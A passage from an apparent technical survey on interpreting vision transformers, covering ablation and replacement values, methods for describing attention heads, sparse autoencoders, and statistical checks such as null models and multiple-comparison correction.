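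This is also the main limitation. If two heads can each fully compensate for the loss of the other, removing either one alone has no effect and leaves the investigator with no known group to start from. The only options would be to use random ablation or to test every pair of heads, and a ViT-B/16 has 10,296 pairs.

Removing a part can have a small effect even when no backup has taken over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is called self-repair. A backup head might add 0.3 once the first head is gone, or a later part might have been subtracting 0.3 in response to the first head and stopped when that head was removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported both patterns in language models. After a layer was ablated, a later attention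 layer contributed more, and feed-forward units that had been counteracting the ablated layer did so less.

A second ablation can distinguish these explanations. If the later part is a backup, switching it off has no effect while the first head is on, but lowers the logit by 0.3 once the first head is off. If the later part was counteracting the first head, switching it off raises the logit by 0.3 while the first head is on and has no effect once that head is off.

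### Choosing a replacement value

An ablation has to replace a part's value with another one, because a transformer has no "off" value for the part. Common replacements are zero, the part's mean value over many inputs, and its value on another randomly chosen input, which is called resampling. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model.

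*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a formula that treats every replacement value for a unit as a dose, on a scale where the unit's value on a true input is at +1 and its value on a matching false input is at −1. If those values are 5 and 3, zero lands at −4. Setting the unit to zero is then like giving the model a much stronger signal of "false" than it would normally get.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put it in a state it never encountered in training. Importance should reflect only deletion, so they replace the part with the constant that does the least damage:

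$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the normal output, $M_A(X, a)$ is the output with part $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses for different constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

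The choice of ablation method can matter, as an example with a part that takes the values −2 and 2 equally often shows. The part's mean is zero, so zero and mean ablation are the same. The table gives the average squared error in the output for two models that use the part differently.

| Output of the model | Zero or mean | Resampling | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part's value squared | 16 | 0 | 0 |
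| The part's value | 4 | 8 | 4 |

In the first model the output is always 4, so it doesn't depend on the information the part carries, but mean ablation makes the part look important. In the second model the output does depend on that information, and resampling doubles the apparent damage by adding information from another input.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and feed-forward units of GPT-2 Small, using the same name task as Gong and colleagues. For the median part, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage the older methods measured therefore came from spoofing.

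Optimal ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. If the investigator fits the constant only on pictures of dogs, the best constant may be one that leads the model to answer "dog". The ablated model would then still answer correctly, even if the intact model relies mainly on that part to recognise dogs. Fitting the constant on many classes makes this less likely.

The methods also need different levels of access. Zero ablation requires only the ability to switch a part off. Replacing the part's output with its mean, or with its value on another input, requires reading its activations, although a service could do this without showing them to the investigator. Li and Janson find the optimal constant by gradient descent, which normally requires the weights.

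### Later evidence on replacement values

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) confirms that the replacement value can change the conclusion, but not in every experiment. It identified the parts of a transformer that a prediction needs. When it replaced those parts, the results for zero, mean and resampled values agreed to within seven percentage points. When it kept those parts and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampled values.

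The clearest result for vision transformers concerns register tokens, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch and give the model somewhere to store information about the whole image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) replaced these tokens in several ways and measured how well a simple classifier could label ImageNet images from the model's features. For the small version of DINOv3, accuracy was 62.0% with the normal registers, 25.4% with zeros, 62.1% with the registers' mean values, and 62.0% with either matched random noise or registers from other images. Accuracy on this task therefore depends on having plausible values in those positions, but hardly on which image they came from.

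Replacing some tokens with their mean does reduce accuracy. When Parodi and colleagues did this to the class token, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zeros. The Base-size models showed the same pattern for registers.

These results do not necessarily invalidate COAR's scores, although Shah and colleagues set weights to zero. They warn that ablation shifts a model's activations away from their normal range instead of truly removing a part, and that the scores predict the effects of that shift. On the ResNet-18, they got similar scores when they halved the outputs of the selected parts instead. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that replacing weights in the language model Gemma-3-1B with their overall mean had nearly the same effect as zeroing them. This is less reassuring, because the mean weight was close to zero.

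Even a sensible replacement value disturbs the layers that follow. To measure how much of the damage any disturbance of the same size would cause, Kousar and Zia replaced the output of each attention layer in DeiT-Small, an ordinary ViT, with its mean, then applied the same change with its coordinates shuffled. The two changes had significantly different effects on accuracy in seven of the 12 layers, and the mean replacement was worse in five of those seven. In the first layer, the mean replacement lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and the shuffled change lowered it by 10.1. In the five layers without a significant difference, the drop in accuracy gave no clear evidence that the model had lost anything specific to the layer.

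## Describing what attention heads do from their activations

Switching off an attention head can show that a model depends on it, but not what the head does. Describing its function requires examining the values it computes, which takes activation access and, for most methods, the weights. Open models provide both and also let investigators check black-box inferences. For example, if masking parts of photographs suggests that a classifier relies on their backgrounds, an investigator with activation access can look for the heads that carry background information.

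The four methods below all have results on vision transformers. They describe a head by the visual features it adds to the final vector, the class it supports, the kind of information it compares, or the pattern of its attention.

### Splitting the final vector into contributions

Each step of a ViT adds its output to the existing tokens, so the final class token is a sum:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{c}_0 + \sum_i \mathbf{c}_i$$

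Here $\mathbf{c}_0$ is the token's starting value, and $\mathbf{c}_i$ is what head or feed-forward unit $i$ added directly. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) introduces a program that finds these contributions by tracing the computation of $\mathbf{z}$ backwards until it reaches a nonlinear step. The program also works on Swin and MaxViT, two variants that organise attention differently.

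A contribution is a list of several hundred numbers with no obvious meaning. To translate it into words, Balasubramanian and colleagues use CLIP, whose image and text encoders produce vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a beach lands near the word "beach". They learn a linear map $f_i$ from each part's contributions to this space by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{c}_i),\, \mathbf{z}_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I \big\rVert_F$$

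The first term makes the translated contributions add up to a vector that points the same way as CLIP's own vector for the image. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises maps that stretch some directions more than others, so a head whose output varies mainly with shape should still do so after translation.

The investigator then scores each part for each visual feature. For "location", the investigator takes the CLIP vectors of words such as "beach", "forest" and "city", and measures how strongly the part's translated contribution points in those directions for each image. The score is the correlation, across images, between these measurements and the same measurements of the whole translated vector.

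Balasubramanian and colleagues scored 65 components in DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, a number that matches the 60 attention heads and five feed-forward blocks of the last five layers. They found that several components often carried the same feature, especially in models trained on ImageNet, and that one component could carry several features.

They tested the scores on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. In each model, they chose the ten parts most associated with location but not with birds, and replaced each part's contribution with its mean. The table shows the accuracy before and after, in percent.

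| Model | Water bird on water | Water bird on land | Land bird on water | Land bird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.0 → 81.4 | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
| DINO | 98.5 → 94.4 | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DeiT | 98.5 → 97.1 | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
| DINOv2 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 100.0 → 99.7 |

Accuracy rose on images where the bird and the background conflict and fell on images where they match. General damage to the model would have lowered all four accuracies, so the ten parts did carry background information that the classifier was using.

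The evidence for the text descriptions is weaker. DeiT has its own vector for each ImageNet class, so Balasubramanian and colleagues could find each part's ten most dominant classes without CLIP. They compared these with the ten classes they got after translation, and on average only 18.5% matched exactly. Some of the others were close, but an investigator should not rely much on any single word.

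The score also doesn't measure the size of a head's contribution, because scaling a quantity down doesn't change its correlation with another. A head that always contributes 1% of the total would get a perfect score of 1. The method counts only direct contributions, so if a head in layer 3 passes information to a head in layer 11, what the later head adds doesn't count toward the earlier head's score.

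### Heads aligned with a class

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, use a simpler score that does not need CLIP. They represent a concept by a vector $\mathbf{v}$ and measure how closely each head's contribution points in the same direction. For a ViT classifier, the vector for "tabby cat" is the row of the output layer that produces the "tabby cat" logit. With $\mathbf{a}_h(x)$ as head $h$'s contribution to the class token for image $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ as a set of images of tabby cats, the score is

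$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \cos\angle\big(\mathbf{a}_h(x), \mathbf{v}\big)$$

A concept that has no row in the output layer needs another vector, such as the average activation on examples of the concept minus the average on other inputs. Su and colleagues sort the heads by score and keep the few whose scores stand out above the rest. In their experiments, they kept three heads per concept in the ViT and five or ten in language models.

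Su and colleagues used a ViT-B/32, which has 144 heads and 32-pixel patches, and 200 training images for each label. The three heads they chose for "tabby cat" were mostly in the final layers. They then multiplied the outputs of the chosen heads by a number $s$ that they varied from 1 to −1. This lowered the accuracy on the target label to 0%, while the model's overall accuracy fell much less on average. For some labels the side effects were larger, perhaps because similar classes share heads.

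How much this shows depends on $s$. Suppose the "tabby cat" logit is 10, of which the three heads contribute 1.5, and the next highest logit is 8. Switching the heads off ($s = 0$) lowers the "tabby cat" logit to 8.5, so the answer is still right. Reversing them ($s = -1$) lowers it to 7, so the answer is wrong. An error at $s = -1$ therefore shows that the heads can suppress a label, but not that the model needs them to recognise it.

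The same arithmetic explains how three heads can be enough to erase a label even if many heads carry the same feature, as Balasubramanian and colleagues found. If ten heads each add 1 to a logit that leads by 4, switching off three leaves a lead of 1, but reversing their contributions turns the lead into a deficit of 2. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not establish causation, and that the chosen set may include unnecessary heads or miss necessary ones.

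### Separating position from content

Neither of these scores explains why a head attends to one patch and not another. In a ViT, two patches can match because of where they are, what they show, or both. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, separate these possibilities by splitting the activation of the patch at position $p$ in image $x$ into three parts:

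$$\mathbf{a}_p(x) = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{m}_p + \mathbf{r}_p(x)$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average over all images and positions. The position part $\mathbf{m}_p$ is the average over images at position $p$, minus $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. The content part $\mathbf{r}_p(x)$ is whatever remains.

For example, suppose there are two images with two patches each, and every activation is a single number:

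| | Left patch | Right patch |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Average over images | 8 | 4 |

The overall average is 6, so the position part is +2 on the left and −2 on the right. The content part is +1 on the left and −1 on the right in image 1, and the signs are reversed in image 2. For example, the left patch of image 1 is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9.

The second step applies this split to attention. A head's score for a query token $\mathbf{a}$ and a key token $\mathbf{b}$ depends on $W$, the product of its query and key matrices. Singular value decomposition divides $W$ into up to 64 modes:

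$$\mathbf{a}^{\top} W \mathbf{b} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{u}_i)(\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$$

Mode $i$ raises the score in proportion to $\sigma_i$ when the query token points along $\mathbf{u}_i$ and the key token points along $\mathbf{v}_i$. Each token is a sum of three parts, so each mode's term expands into nine products.

In the example, suppose the head has one mode of strength 1 that multiplies the two activations. When the left patch of image 1 attends to the right patch, the score is 9 × 3 = 27. The two overall averages contribute 6 × 6 = 36, the two position parts 2 × (−2) = −4, and the two content parts 1 × (−1) = −1. The two products of a position part and a content part add 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−2) = −4. The remaining four products each include one overall average and happen to cancel, so the total is 36 − 4 − 1 − 4 = 27.

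Doshi and colleagues measured the energy (squared size) of each kind of product on 5,000 ImageNet images. They compared a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images with a DINOv2 model of the same size trained without labels. In both models, products of two content parts had the most energy, followed by products of content and position. DINOv2 had more energy in the content-position products than the ViT-B/16 did in every layer.

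Most modes and many heads dealt mainly with one kind of information. Some heads mostly matched content with content, some matched content with position, and others matched position with position.

The position part can also include the content of the photographs. Photographs often have sky at the top, so the average activation of the top patches will contain traces of sky, which this method counts as position. Repeating the calculation with every photograph upside down would show how much of the position part comes from this content.

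Doshi and colleagues checked the split by training linear classifiers to predict a patch's position. Classifiers given the full activations were almost perfect in early layers and about 20% accurate in the deepest ones, compared with about 0.5% by chance. Classifiers given only the content part did no better than chance.

However, this second result was almost guaranteed. Subtracting the average at each position makes every position's average zero, so a linear classifier trained on the same images can't tell the positions apart. The content part could still reveal position through the size of its values, for example if they are always 1 or −1 at one position and 5 or −5 at another.

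Energy is also an imperfect measure of influence. The 36 in the example comes from the overall averages, so it is the same for every patch that the left patch could attend to. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax's output, so this large term has no effect on how the left patch divides its attention.

### Router heads

Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Lens*, describe heads from their attention weights alone, with no need for the model's weights. They treat the patches of an image as a network in which attention determines the strength of each link. Let $A_{mn}$ be the average of the attention from patch $m$ to patch $n$ and from $n$ to $m$. They look for ways to assign a number $x_m$ to each patch that keep

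$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{m,n} A_{mn}(x_m - x_n)^2$$

small for numbers of a fixed overall size. Strongly linked patches then get similar numbers. Giving every patch the same number makes the sum zero but says nothing about the network, so Książek and colleagues take the next three solutions. These are eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Using them as the red, green and blue channels of a picture gives what they call a Laplace map.

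The maps of many heads outline an object or divide it into parts. The maps of other heads show horizontal or vertical stripes, which suggests that each of these heads works along one axis of the image. DINOv2 Small has six of these "convolutional" heads and DINOv2 Base has nine, all between the second and fifth layers.

The maps of "router" heads are almost uniform, with a few isolated spikes. To identify these heads, Książek and colleagues scale each colour channel of a map to run from 0 to 1 and find each channel's most common value. A map passes if at least 96% of its patches (246 of 256) are within 0.1 of that channel's value in all three channels. A head counts as a router if its map passes for at least 75% of 50,000 ImageNet images.

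By this rule, 11 of the 72 heads in the Small DINOv2 model and 17 of the 144 in the Base model are routers. Most are in the first two layers, but the Base model also has a few in later layers, including one in the eighth that meets the rule on 98% of images.

Mathematically, the spikes look more like patches with weak links to the others than like hubs that collect information from other patches and pass it on, as Książek and colleagues suggest. Suppose three patches have links of strength 1 to each other and a fourth has links of only 0.1 to each of them. Assign the patches the numbers (1, 1, 1, −3), multiply each link's strength by the squared difference between the numbers it connects, and add the results. The sum is 3 × 0.1 × 16 = 4.8, or 0.4 after dividing by the sum of the squared numbers, 12. Separating two of the strongly linked patches with (1, −1, 0, 0) gives 3.1. The first solution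 has the lower value, so the weakly linked patch appears in it as a spike.

If the fourth patch were instead a hub, with links of 1 to the other patches and links of only 0.1 between those patches, the assignment that singles out the hub would give 4. Separating two ordinary patches would give 1.3, so the hub would not stand out. The spikes in a router head's map are therefore more likely to be patches that exchange little attention with the rest.

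A weakly linked patch could still store information about the whole image. To test this, Książek and colleagues trained linear classifiers to label images from a single token in the last layer:

| Token | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| Patch with the largest output | 43.8% | 71.7% |
| Spike in a router head's map | 37.7% | 54.8% |
| Ordinary patch from the same map | 41.2% | 47.7% |

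The spikes contain more information about the label than ordinary patches do in the Base model, but less in the Small model. The term "router" therefore describes a pattern, and the function it suggests remains unproven.

### Whether the methods pick the same heads

No one seems to have applied all four methods to the same model and compared the results. The published findings differ on where the notable heads are.

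| Method | Access | What it describes | Location of the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Activations and weights, plus CLIP | Visual features that a part adds | Last layers, the only ones scored |
| Su and colleagues | Activations and weights | The class that a head supports | Mostly final layers |
| Doshi and colleagues | Activations and weights | Whether a head matches position or content | All layers |
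| Książek and colleagues | Attention weights | Pattern of attention between patches | Routers mostly in the first two layers |

These findings are compatible. Methods that measure direct contributions to the final vector favour late heads, because early heads act mostly through later ones. The term "important heads" is therefore unclear unless the investigator says what the heads are important for.

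Even a single method can select different heads on different runs. Książek and colleagues also trained the Base DINOv2 to work with only 24 of its 144 heads, with the training process determining which ones to keep. Three runs that trained it to classify images had 20 of the 24 heads in common. Runs that trained it to imitate the original model's outputs had only two or four in common (the paper gives both numbers).

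The choice of heads still mattered in the second kind of training, where the chosen heads gave an average accuracy of 80.6% and 24 random heads gave 72.7%. Many sets of heads, but not all, can therefore perform about equally well. This fits the redundancy that Balasubramanian and colleagues found.

Książek and colleagues also tried to sort heads into groups by how strongly the class token's attention peaked on each image. The groupings scored between 0.07 and 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly separate groups. They conclude that the groups are tendencies rather than sharp categories.

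Comparing heads across models is even harder. In the versions of DINOv2 with register tokens, the same rule finds 8 routers in the Small size and 21 in the Base size. Only 2 of the 8 and 6 of the 21 have the same layer and head number as a router in the version without registers. Choosing heads at random would give about 1.2 and 2.5 matches, and more if the choice favoured early layers, where routers are more common. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head numbers wouldn't be expected to match if the developers trained the two versions separately. Comparing the number of routers in each layer makes more sense.

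Three of the four papers studied a Base-size DINOv2, so comparing the methods directly would be fairly easy. An investigator could score the same heads on the same images with each method, then measure how well the rankings agree with each other and with the scores from an ablation regression.

### From association to cause

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ranks evidence about a head in five levels. The lowest is a correlation between the head's activity and the behaviour. The higher levels are, in order, being able to decode the relevant information from the head, an effect when someone intervenes on the head, an effect specific to that behaviour, and an account of the mechanism.

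The feature scores of Balasubramanian and colleagues and the alignment scores of Su and colleagues are on the lowest rung. Both groups also ran interventions, which are on the third. Two results partly reach the fourth rung. Accuracy on Waterbirds changed in the direction expected from a loss of background information, and when Su and colleagues suppressed one label, the effect on other labels was limited.

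By contrast, the products that Doshi and colleagues calculate add up exactly to the attention scores that the model uses, so they directly describe part of the mechanism. But a head can match two patches strongly and still have little effect on the answer if later layers don't use what its copied value vector adds. Removing a mode and checking the output would show whether that mode affects the answer.

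Huang's results show that attention heads can affect a task without clearly being specific to it. Huang selected the five heads whose removal most harmed the language model GPT-2 Small's ability to copy a word from earlier in the text. On new examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. However, there was only weak evidence that the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078), and the p-value rose to 0.274 in a larger experiment.

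Likewise, removing a ViT head that scores highly for "dog" might lower accuracy on cats and cars as much as on dogs. An investigator should therefore measure the effect on other classes before labeling the head "dog".

Even when removing a head mainly affects one class, describing the head as a detector of that class may be wrong. If nearly all the ducks in the training images are on water, a head that responds to water may align with "duck", and removing it may lower accuracy on ducks more than on any other class. To test whether the head responds to ducks or to water, the investigator needs images of ducks on land and of water without ducks.

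Huang also found a programming error that can ruin such experiments. Removing the first head requires setting the first 64 numbers to zero before the output matrix mixes the heads together. Setting them to zero after the mixing removes a little of every head instead. On the copying task, the effects measured with this error had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the top five heads had none in common. A ViT-B/16 combines its heads in the same way, so the same error is possible there.

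### Neurons and heads with several meanings

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a neuron that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In a ResNet and a ViT, *VisionLogic* (2025) found that one internal feature could represent several visual concepts, and that several features could represent the same concept.

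An attention head can also do different jobs in different contexts, as one head did in a small transformer cited by *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Removing such a head disrupts all of its jobs at once, so the damage shows that the head is important but not what it does.

One job can also be spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trained a substitute for the attention layers of language models, made of smaller units that are easier to interpret. About a quarter of these units corresponded to several of the original heads.

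Each attention head's output in a ViT-B/16 can vary in 64 independent directions, so one head could add a "striped" feature to the class token for zebras and a "water" feature for ducks. An investigator who looked only at zebras would call it a stripe head. An investigator using the alignment score would list the head under both classes, but only after testing both.

It is therefore better to test each head on many concepts and report how varied the results are. *DeAR* (2026) does this for the last four layers of a ViT-B/16 trained on images and text. It collects the phrases that best describe each head, then uses the concepts those phrases cover to score how specialised the head is. It classes heads with intermediate scores as "mixed", meaning they have no single role.

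The specialised heads that Doshi and colleagues report are compatible with this, because their categories are very broad. A head that matches ears with faces and wheels with cars matches content with content in both cases. They also note that modes are more specialised than heads, since different modes within one head can handle different kinds of information. Modes may therefore be better units to describe than heads.

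Another option is to give up on the model's own units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a long list:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close as possible to the original $\mathbf{x}$. Because only a few features are active at once, each one is more likely to have a single meaning.

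*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied this to every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and its authors labelled 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison, in every layer, both they and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than neurons.

The features also explained individual predictions better than neurons did. The researchers kept the most important features or neurons for a prediction, replaced the others with typical values, and measured how much of the class score remained. For the supervised ViT, the average across selections of different sizes was 94.1% with features, 61.4% with neurons, and 30.2% with randomly chosen features.

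These features describe the tokens after each layer, so they do not show what each head contributed. Splitting the output by both neuron and head might show this, but *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) found that even a single neuron-head pair can respond to unrelated things. That result comes from a version of CLIP built on a convolutional network.

Features can still help check black-box results. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, one feature responds to L-shaped corners that fit within the patch grid, but not to the same corners split across several patches. This supports the earlier explanation of why vision-language models miscount grids whose edges line up with the patches.

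## Checking that a finding is not chance

Many methods for explaining neural networks return plausible results even when the network has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues (2025) collect examples, mostly from language models, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They propose treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives.

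The title refers to a brain-scan experiment by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They divided the scan into 8,064 small volumes, called voxels, and tested each for a change in signal while a photograph was on display. At a p-value threshold of 0.001, 16 voxels passed, including a cluster in the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight, and neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to cluster. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

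Méloux and colleagues say the uncorrected analysis was standard at the time, but in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett says the study was aimed at the "minority" of researchers who still reported uncorrected results.

### Explanations of random networks

In their own version of the dead salmon experiment, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT language model with random weights. Some of the model's internal values correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction for multiple comparisons. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

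Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so its internal values contain some information about the words in a review. The probe can use that information even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

Other methods have similar problems. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which maps of the pixels that matter to a classifier still looked plausible after its weights were randomised. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a second language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted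 when the feature was active. Trained and random networks often got similar scores, especially in the larger models.

Experiments that intervene on a network can also produce spurious findings. One method tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by matching the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, swapping states between inputs, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the matching to be nonlinear and got over 80% of these predictions right on randomly initialised models. They note that this problem does not arise if the matching must be linear.

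### The proposed remedy

Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to specify three things: the questions that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen set and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers.

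In the earlier example of three heads that detect ears and fur, each question could be what the output is for one of the eight settings of the switches. The best explanation that gives each head a separate score is off by 1 on every question, so its mean squared error is 1. An explanation that adds 4 when at least one ear detector is on, and 2 when the fur detector is on, has an error of 0. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report the lowest error they could reach, how uncertain the result is, and whether another explanation does equally well.

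They also propose a test that compares the trained network with random ones. The investigator runs the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one. The investigator then computes the p-value with the permutation formula used for the patch size, with random networks in place of shuffled data.

An early version of the paper tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 random copies for each:

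| What the probe predicts | Model | Result for the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | BERT | No layer significantly better than the random copies |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | Final layers about 25 standard deviations better |

On the sentiment task, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, so all of them would have counted as findings under the usual comparison with chance.

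### Stating the hypothesis and the stopping rule

Before collecting data, the researcher should write down the hypothesis, including which part of the model it concerns, how to measure the effect and what result would count as a failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a reader who sees only a claim such as "this head is an induction head" can't tell whether the researcher found a mechanism or fitted an explanation to noise. If the researcher fixes a numerical threshold in advance, a claim that misses it has clearly failed, and nobody can quietly replace that claim with a weaker one.

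The result can depend on the choice of measure. *Interpretability As A Science* describes a model that outputs 0.4 and −0.2 on two inputs, and an altered version that outputs −2.9 and 3.1. Both pairs add up to 0.2, so the average change is zero even though both outputs changed a lot. The average squared change would reveal the difference. An investigator who tries both measures and reports the better one has two chances of a false positive.

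The investigator also needs to fix the number of images before testing. If they test a head after each of five equal batches of images and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive for a typical test is about 14% instead of 5%.

Méloux and colleagues exempt exploration from these rules because its purpose is to produce hypotheses. An investigator can look through attention maps freely and then test whatever seems interesting on other images.

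### Choosing a null model

A null model is a version of the data or the network in which the claimed effect is absent. The right one depends on the claim:

| Claim about a ViT | Suitable null model |
|---|---|
| A head's output is related to the image's label | The same outputs, with the labels shuffled among the images |
| Training produced this relation | ViTs of the same design with random weights |
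| One particular layer contributes to it | The same ViT with only that layer's weights randomised |
| A single neuron represents it | The layer's activations after a random rotation |
| This head matters more than other heads | Random heads from the same layer, with outputs of similar size |
| Ablation removed information | A random disturbance of the same size |

Suppose a probe on one head's output recognises photographs of dogs with 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With shuffled labels, the accuracy falls to about 50%, so the head's output contains information about dogs. If the same head position in ViTs with random weights gives between 78% and 82%, there is no evidence that training put the information there. If other heads in the trained ViT also give about 80%, the information is not specific to this head. All three results can be true at once, so an investigator who ran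 only the shuffled-label test might wrongly call the head a dog detector.

The random rotation mixes a layer's neurons but preserves everything a linear probe can read from the whole layer, so it is useful only for checking claims about individual neurons. Kousar and Zia's shuffled changes to the layers of a ViT are an example of the last row.

A claim about what a head does involves a similar choice. *Interpretability As A Science* distinguishes between comparing a proposed function with other functions and comparing a part with other parts. For example, "matches patches by colour" may predict a head's attention better than "matches patches by position" does. But if every head in the layer matches by colour, this head doesn't have a special role.

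Researchers can also randomise the method they use to study the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on language models but kept each feature's direction close to a random starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing the model's answers, they scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones scored 0.72.

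However, this null model still allows a lot of learning. The directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length could be new. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the autoencoders were clearly worse at reconstructing the activations and at editing. The results still show that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the features are the model's own. The earlier evidence that such features explain a ViT's predictions better than neurons would be stronger with this control.

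### The structure in random networks

Heap and colleagues acknowledge an objection to comparisons with random networks. A random network still performs a simple computation that may preserve or even strengthen patterns in its input, so the features an autoencoder finds there may correctly describe those patterns. The same should be true of a random ViT, which turns a blue patch and a green patch into different tokens, so a probe might distinguish beaches from forests. The dead salmon's brain, by contrast, contained no information about the photographs.

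Comparing trained ViTs with random ones limits what the investigator can claim. If both do equally well, the information is present, but the result is not evidence that training created a mechanism to detect beaches. It also doesn't show that the trained model makes no use of the information. A classifier could rely heavily on colour, which random networks also preserve, and an ablation experiment could reveal this.

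Similar interpretability scores also do not prove that two networks contain the same features. Heap and colleagues found that the features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few words. In the later layers of trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words, but the score did not capture this difference. They also cite two earlier studies that did find clear differences, one on single-layer transformers and one on models trained on chess games.

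How the investigator randomises the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, and the resulting networks resembled the trained ones more closely than freshly initialised models did. A freshly initialised ViT may therefore be too weak a baseline. To find out what the layers add to the input, an investigator can keep the trained patch and position embeddings and randomise everything else, much as Méloux and colleagues did with place names.

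### Correcting for 144 heads

A ViT-B/16 has 144 attention heads. If none of them has any real effect and the investigator tests each at p < 0.05, about 7 (144 × 0.05) will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144 ≈ 0.00035. This keeps the probability of even one false finding at or below 5%. It also requires many shuffles, because the smallest p-value that a permutation test can give with $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$. To reach the threshold, the investigator needs

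$$\frac{1}{B+1} \le \frac{0.05}{144}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B \ge 2{,}879$$

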